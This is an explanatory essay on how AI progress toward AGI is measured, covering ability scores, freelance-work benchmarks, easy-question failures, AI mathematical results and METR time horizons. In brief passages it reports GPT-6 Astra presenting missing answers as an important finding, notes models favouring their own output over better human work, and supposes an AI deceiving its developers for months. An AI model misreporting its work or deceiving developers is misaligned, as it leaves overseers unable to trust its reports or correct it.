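The paper divides each ability into narrower ones with their own weights. Long-term memory storage, for instance, gives 4 points for linking new pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The paper gives kinds of task and examples but no fixed set of questions. Evaluators grade the answers by hand and may use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the score, but two evaluators could reach different totals for the same model.

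GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it did not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Genewein and colleagues also noted this lack of continual learning. GPT-5 also scored zero out of 4 for avoiding invented facts and zero out of 2 for visual reasoning.

The score rose by 30 points between the two models, which OpenAI released 29 months apart. At that rate, it would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But none of that gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked. Reaching 100% by then would therefore require progress to begin in areas where the score had recorded none.

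There seem to be no official scores for models newer than GPT-5, since Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page in August 2026. Later models would almost certainly do better on some parts of the test. GPT-5 failed the adaptation test, in which a system has to infer an unstated rule from feedback. The interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 require something similar, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes them as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That closes one gap, but adaptation is worth only one point in the overall score, compared with ten for memory.

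### Whether a test made for people suits machines

Psychologists can measure a person's abilities with a few short tests because human abilities tend to go together. An adult who can solve calculus problems can nearly always remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a person. The groups of abilities that factor analysis found in people may therefore not hold for machines, and a model's good result on one sample of tasks is weaker evidence that it can do the rest than a person's would be.

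The same question can also measure different things in a child and in a language model. A large vocabulary is a sign that a child learns easily, because the child learned each word from a limited number of encounters. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its vocabulary is little evidence of how easily it learns.

Intelligence tests also leave out much of what every healthy adult can do, since a question that everyone answers correctly does not distinguish one person from another. A machine may lack some of these abilities, and the tests would not show it. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by including some very easy tasks, such as recognising everyday objects, and by testing narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They still cannot include abilities so universal that nobody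 has thought to test them.

The total hides weaknesses even when the tests are good. A system with no lasting memory could score 90%, and most people would not call it the equal of an educated adult, any more than an employer would be content with someone who forgot the job every night. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues on these grounds against the ordinary average, which lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another. It uses the family of generalised means:

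M(p) = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + ... + xₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores for each ability, as fractions of full marks. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and the lower p is, the more a weak area pulls down the result. GPT-5 scores 57% with p = 1 and 49% with p = ½. As p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* averages the results over a range of values of p and gets about 24% for GPT-5.

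The lower figure is a useful correction, but choosing which kind of mean to use is as much a judgment as weighting the scores equally was. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 the same score as a pocket calculator, which is absurd. How much a gap in ability matters depends on whether the system can work around it. Someone with severe amnesia can manage some kinds of work with a good notebook, and an AI agent can likewise save files for its next session. Ten separate scores can't be combined into a measure of how well such workarounds succeed, so it makes sense to give models whole jobs and see whether they finish them.

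### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, does this with freelance projects that clients can commission online. It contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's result to be at least as good.

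| When published | AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each | about 50 each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

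The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November ones from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. With 240 projects, chance could move the latest figure by about six points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

Some of the gain comes from the Center for AI Safety pairing its July models with stronger "scaffolding", the programs that give a model tools and keep it working on a task. This hardly weakens the evidence for a forecaster, since people will use models with the best scaffolding they can get, but it makes it harder to tell how much the models themselves improved.

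A larger doubt is how well the projects represent a whole profession. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests. They expected progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A clear brief spares a freelancer part of the work, such as finding out what the client needs or noticing that the brief is wrong.

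Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to include more of that work by testing models on its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

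In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye count that as failure, because a colleague would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Partial credit can mislead, because an experiment can be mostly competent and still reach a wrong conclusion. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models under study could produce, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then wrongly presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

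In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Again, no model reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor's work on a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

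No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch keeps its list. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, "no model passed" will stay true until none are left, which makes it useless as a warning. The average score and the number of removed tasks are more informative. The test is also small and covers one unusual employer, though it does include work that nobody had simplified to make it easy to grade.

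These results make a single score for breadth look even less dependable. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten human abilities but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index, as a reader pointed out under the article by Hong and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but they finished 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Models' strengths also differ by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical version of the index but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), found the same weakness in GPT-6 Astra's successor, which led overall on 206 professional tasks but did badly at software engineering.

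### Errors on easy questions

Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concluded that Anthropic's model "almost" met this definition. "Jagged" commonly describes abilities that are very strong in some areas and very weak in others. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

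AI models still make simple errors, however. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as naming the colour of the third letter in each word of a pictured neon sign, or counting the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so a model that gets one right by luck or memory must still answer the others.

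The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Part of the drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters because long jobs consist of many easy steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest.

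Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Other tests point to the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks. Misperceiving what was in the image caused 53% of them, failing to infer something out of view, such as an object behind an obstacle, caused 41%, and faulty logic caused only 5%. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses across models.

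Since models from competing companies fail in the same way, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training data or the way they convert images into a form the network can use. If the problem has a single solution, the gap might close for all of them within months, but it could also need a different approach.

Either way, Humanity's First Exam is not a good measure of how often models blunder in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, and only if a failure would seem absurd for such a capable system. The result is strong evidence that models have gaps in their abilities, and it disproves any claim that a model reliably does whatever an ordinary person can do. But a different sample of questions would be needed to show that the gaps are common enough to keep a model below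 the level of AGI, which requires matching people on most tasks, not all.

### Mathematics and computing in autumn 2026

The evidence for depth changed much faster. In June 2026, mathematicians gave AI systems the second set of "First Proof" problems, ten questions from current research, and the best model solved six or seven (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

Three months later, on September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the equations give infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a flow that blows up under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the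 proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can occur without any outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes the proof.

AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, in which a computer receives a list of conditions on n yes-or-no choices, each involving three of them, and must decide whether any combination of choices meets every condition. Checking all combinations takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, a better method might replace the 2 with a smaller number above 1, but no method could avoid exponential growth. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*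 (October 2026) recounts that OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof on October 26, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives another proof. One of Anthropic's internal models had found the core of it on October 16 without human input. The new methods are still slow, and the larger question of whether P equals NP remains open.

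In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Kelly and colleagues mention that the proof of its generalised form has a version written for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. AI has also produced a few results outside mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

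Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually everything. Surely fewer experts than that have worked seriously on Navier–Stokes, and nobody coordinated them. Still, the whole profession had failed to solve these problems for decades, or in Riemann's case for more than a century and a half. AI has now succeeded on a handful of questions where large numbers of experts had failed. Unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess, these results came from general models.

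The 10,000 agents are also an example of what Genewein and colleagues call group agency. Together they worked 880,000 hours in less than four days, about as many as 440 people work in a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but the comparison gives an idea of how a company can turn computing power into something like a large research institute. The depth of a single model's abilities is therefore a poor guide to what its developer can achieve with many copies.

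In some cases it is less certain how much of the thinking the machines did themselves. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work that Buckmaster was doing with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents carried it through. That would still be remarkable, but it would be weaker evidence of superhuman depth. The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence because the model found the algorithm's core alone.

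Famous successes are also a biased sample. A better measure of how deep AI's mathematical ability goes would be how many problems the systems solve from a list of open problems chosen in advance. "First Proof" uses this design, but each batch has only ten questions.

### Why proofs are a special case

A proof can be extremely hard to find and still easy to check. A program such as Lean can check many proofs without becoming less reliable, and it rejects invalid arguments however persuasive they are. A large number of agents can therefore solve problems that a single agent would almost always fail to solve. Suppose each of 10,000 agents works independently and has one chance in 2,000 of finding a correct proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000, or more than 99%. On average, about five agents will find a correct proof, and the checker will identify which ones.

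Now suppose that the agents write proposals for economic policy, and again one in 2,000 is excellent. There will still be about five excellent proposals among the 10,000, but no program can find them. Someone has to judge the proposals, and if the judge is unreliable, adding agents mostly adds more to read. Hong's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work suggests that today's models can't yet do this checking in research.

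The comparison is only a sketch, because real agents share their work and build on it. The agents must have been very good at choosing what to try, and a checker can amplify that skill. But there are so many possible arguments that blind guessing would never find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even with a checker to test each guess.

The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI can surpass organised experts in fields where someone has stated the problem exactly and a machine can verify the answer. Much of software and chip design also has tests that a computer can run, and a hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked. A system that was superhuman only in these areas could do great good or harm. The evidence is much weaker for law, management, most of biology and other fields where answers are slow or difficult to check, and a strict definition of ASI requires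 superhuman ability in nearly all of them.

People still outperform AI systems at some well-defined tasks. One is Slay the Spire, a strategy video game with clear rules and a clear result. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the highest. Top human players win an estimated 85% there. A clear result is apparently not enough for AI to match the best players, perhaps because a player gets one run at a time and can't discard a bad decision as easily as a failed proof.

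### Hassabis's test

In all the mathematical cases, people had already posed the question. Etzioni made a similar objection to victories in games. Kanchwala reports that Demis Hassabis has proposed a test in which the machine would have to work out more of the question itself. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

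The year 1911 is a good choice for this test. By then physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had begun to connect gravity with acceleration. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. But nobody had yet treated gravity as the curvature of space and time. To take that step, a system would have to invent the concept as well as do the calculations. It could then test its theory on Mercury's orbit, and the graders would know the right answer.

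Running the test properly would be difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a single sentence about curved space-time in the training data could give the answer away. If developers removed everything doubtful, the remaining text would be tiny by today's standards, so a failure might mean only that the system had too little to learn from. The examiners could also give too much help, since a prompt such as "Find a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity" already contains a large part of the discovery.

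The test is a very demanding sign of AGI, since almost no human could pass it. It fits Hassabis's definition, which covers the full range of human cognitive abilities and so includes Einstein's, but a system could fail and still match most people at most tasks. A pass would be more informative about depth, because it would show that a machine could find a new way of looking at a problem, in addition to solving problems that people had already set out. Developers could repeat the test with other years and discoveries to check whether the first success was a fluke.

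## How long a task an AI can finish alone

An AI model that can do each of the many steps in a freelance project or research experiment may still fail to complete the whole task. METR therefore measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a skilled person needs to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person, so the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended.

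### How METR calculates a time horizon

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the one shell script among four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies up to 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

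METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of these tasks, with bonuses for success and speed, and its own staff timed the very short ones. Together they spent 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. For instance, attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks.

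Each model then tried each task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code. A program scored the results. An attempt counted as a success only if it met a standard that METR had based on human work, so a nearly finished job usually counted as a failure.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. This S-shaped curve gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

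P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and the researchers fit h and β for each model. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

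Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing this by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours. That makes it shorter by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
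|---|---|
| 64 hours | 23% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 99% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The last two rows are less dependable because they rely on the curve keeping its shape. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

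An AI's chance of completing a task as long as its 50% horizon can be far above or below 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it repeatedly on the same task would therefore help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

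METR also would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. For the same reason, the 880,000 hours that OpenAI's agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem are not a time horizon.

### Growth from 2019 to 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. The horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). Models had become better at logical reasoning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. In 12 of 31 failed attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32 failures, and its most common fault was stopping too early.

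METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased those that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for most recent models rose, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. The measured speed of progress depends on which tasks METR includes and the year the trend line begins.

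By then the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. In March, after METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because a model that fails at very few tasks provides little evidence of where its limit lies.

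| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

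In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned that METR's chart of AI time horizons might soon be obsolete (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In May METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make something work as well as possible, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

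Models did worse where the work required judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier if a program can check them. METR's results therefore show a gap similar to the one between proofs and policy proposals.

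The new doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the original seven, which means the horizon grows tenfold in a year rather than 3.3-fold. At about 110 days, it lies between the doubling times of 131 and 89 days that METR had already calculated in January. The November figure is therefore good evidence that the faster growth has lasted, but not that growth sped up further during 2026.

The 27 hours are also only slightly above Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are harder, but the forecast may have been better than it seemed in March.

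### How reliable the figures are

The human completion times are the weakest part of the data. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Paying experts to spend days on a task they may not finish is expensive. Long tasks also tend to have complicated success criteria that a person has to check.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. METR uses only successful human attempts to set a task's length, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. Including them raises the estimated task lengths and increases the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR happened to hire unusually fast or slow people throughout, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours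 could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the growth rate, but lacks the data to test this. If so, long tasks would take an ordinary professional more time than METR estimated, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reports.

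Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the calculation cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian questions the assumption that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

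This is one case of the wider problem described in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which is that AI ability has no true scale. Any trend that starts with GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, therefore probably exaggerates progress. The rise from one hour to 27 hours lies beyond the easy stretch, so it is more impressive than the same multiple would have been earlier.

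When the set of tasks is small, a developer can also raise its score without much general progress. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks between two and four hours long, and that most of them came from cybersecurity contests. A company could have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even though METR keeps most of its tasks secret.

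### Extending the trend

Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, a working month, as the horizon to forecast. They thought that AI with such a horizon would transform society even at 50% reliability and might be able to cause catastrophic harm. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.63 doublings, or about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table gives the same calculation for a working year of 2,000 hours and for a working month at 80% reliability, assuming that the 80% horizon stays at one-fifth of the 50% horizon.

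| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours at 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% | 4.9 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 2,000 hours at 50% | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI systems to reach a horizon of one month between late 2028 and early 2031. They said this could happen in 2027 or early 2028 if the faster growth since 2024 continued, which it has.

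These dates depend on the 27-hour figure being roughly right, but they depend more on the doubling time. If METR's horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by about four months. If the doubling time returned to its old value, the first date would come nine months later and the last 21 months later. The dates also apply only to tasks like METR's.

The growth rate could well change. Growth since 2024 may come partly from training models to carry out long series of actions, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a large share of developers' computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November. Computing power may also become harder to increase.

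AI that speeds up AI research would have the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is already making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to.

The new rate leaves little time to respond. Suppose governments and companies need a year to prepare for models with a one-month horizon. If horizons double every seven months, they can wait until the best model's horizon reaches 51 hours, but with a doubling time of 3.6 months they have to start at about 17 hours. METR's tasks had stopped giving reliable results at 16 hours, so anyone waiting for a reliable measurement would have started late.

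### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks come mostly from software and research, and horizons differ widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other tests. In mathematics contests, science questions and programming, horizons ranged from 50 minutes to more than three hours, and doubled every two to six months. Where models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

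If task length grows equally fast in two fields, a field that is behind by a factor of 100 trails by 6.6 doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Self-driving cars were improving much more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year, and at that pace the same gap would mean a delay of 11 years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

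The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and need little background knowledge, and a single mistake rarely does much harm. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or a limited resource that the model must not waste. For each additional point, the success rate was about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Messiness doesn't seem to have stopped progress, though, since success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points among both the messier and the tidier ones.

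That reply covers only moderately messy work. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 properties and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. These tasks therefore can't show whether progress is as fast on messier work. Hong found that every model fell short on Epoch AI's own work, which is closer to the messy end of the scale.

Background knowledge also makes a large difference. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve real problems from METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. The models' results matched the contractors' times. A horizon of 27 hours may therefore correspond to only 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

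Automatic scoring also overstates the models' abilities. METR found that the models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. A program may pass every test and still have faults that a colleague would want fixed.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the strongest case that all this matters. It compares forecasts of the time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. An extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

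Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's 27 hours is a 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is usually a fifth as long, which would make it about 5.4 hours, still 27 times OpenAI's figure.

Naam also discusses the objection that some requests inside a company are impossible. METR checks that a person can do each of its tasks, but nobody checks this for the requests employees make of a model. If 15% of those requests can't succeed, the model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone makes the 80% horizon another five times shorter. A difference of about fivefold would remain, which messiness and missing background could easily explain. So the data from OpenAI and Google don't refute METR's measurements, but they do show that reading a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over can be badly wrong. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*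 notes that many people who share the chart take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

### Whether 50% is too low a standard

One argument in the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a 50% success rate is excellent if a person checks the results and discards the failures, but disastrous if the results go straight to customers. Unsupervised commercial use would need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. In the example with a 16-hour horizon, requiring even 95% limits the model to tasks of about half an hour.

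The professionals whom METR hired also failed often, succeeding in 286 of 558 timed attempts at the tasks of a minute or more, although METR encouraged them to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. The choice of a 50% success rate hardly affects the trend, since the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days in the original data and the 80% horizon every 213.

For extreme risks, the success rate that matters depends on the danger. A hacker who can try again after each failure may need to succeed only a few per cent of the time, so a 50% standard would give warning too late. An AI system that has to deceive its developers for months, and would lose its chance if caught once, might need a 99% success rate.

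### Whether any horizon would mark AGI

The researcher Richard Ngo has proposed describing an AGI by how long people can work on a task and still be outperformed by it. A "one-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for each task. Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours, about a month of work, partly because of this definition, but they do not equate a 167-hour horizon with a one-month AGI. Ngo's definition covers most intellectual tasks, while a 167-hour horizon on METR's tests would cover software and research tasks and require success only half the time.

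Kwa and colleagues argue that AGI would have an infinite horizon. If a system has at least a 50% chance of completing each task that experts can complete, its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task. Such a system may still be no better than the experts. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to start growing faster than exponentially before such a system arrived.

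This conclusion depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI only has to match typical skilled adults, and most professionals fail at a six-month software project when they work alone, then a system could count as AGI with a horizon of less than six months. A system with an infinite horizon in software would still not be AGI if it could not read a floor plan or remember a conversation.

No particular number of hours can therefore serve as the mark of AGI. A steady shortening of the doubling time would be a better sign, but it is hard to detect early. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then become infinite after 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. After the first year, it would be only 1.4 times as long as if the doubling time had stayed at 3.6 months, a difference well within the uncertainty for a single model. After the second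 year, with twelve months left, it would be nearly 14 times as long.

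## How far AI speeds up AI research

If the doubling time of AI progress keeps shrinking, the most likely cause will be AI that does AI research. AI research acceleration is the factor by which the use of AI speeds up AI progress. At a factor of 2, developers make as much progress in one year as they would in two without AI.

Many researchers regard the use of AI to speed up AI research as the main precursor of superintelligence because it could be a cause as well as a sign. A model that does useful research helps build its successor, which may be able to do even more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which AI agents make progress in months that would take many years at the current rate.

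Forecasts of when AI research could proceed without people differ considerably. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a little under 30%, up from about 15% earlier.

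### When the feedback loop accelerates, holds steady or fades

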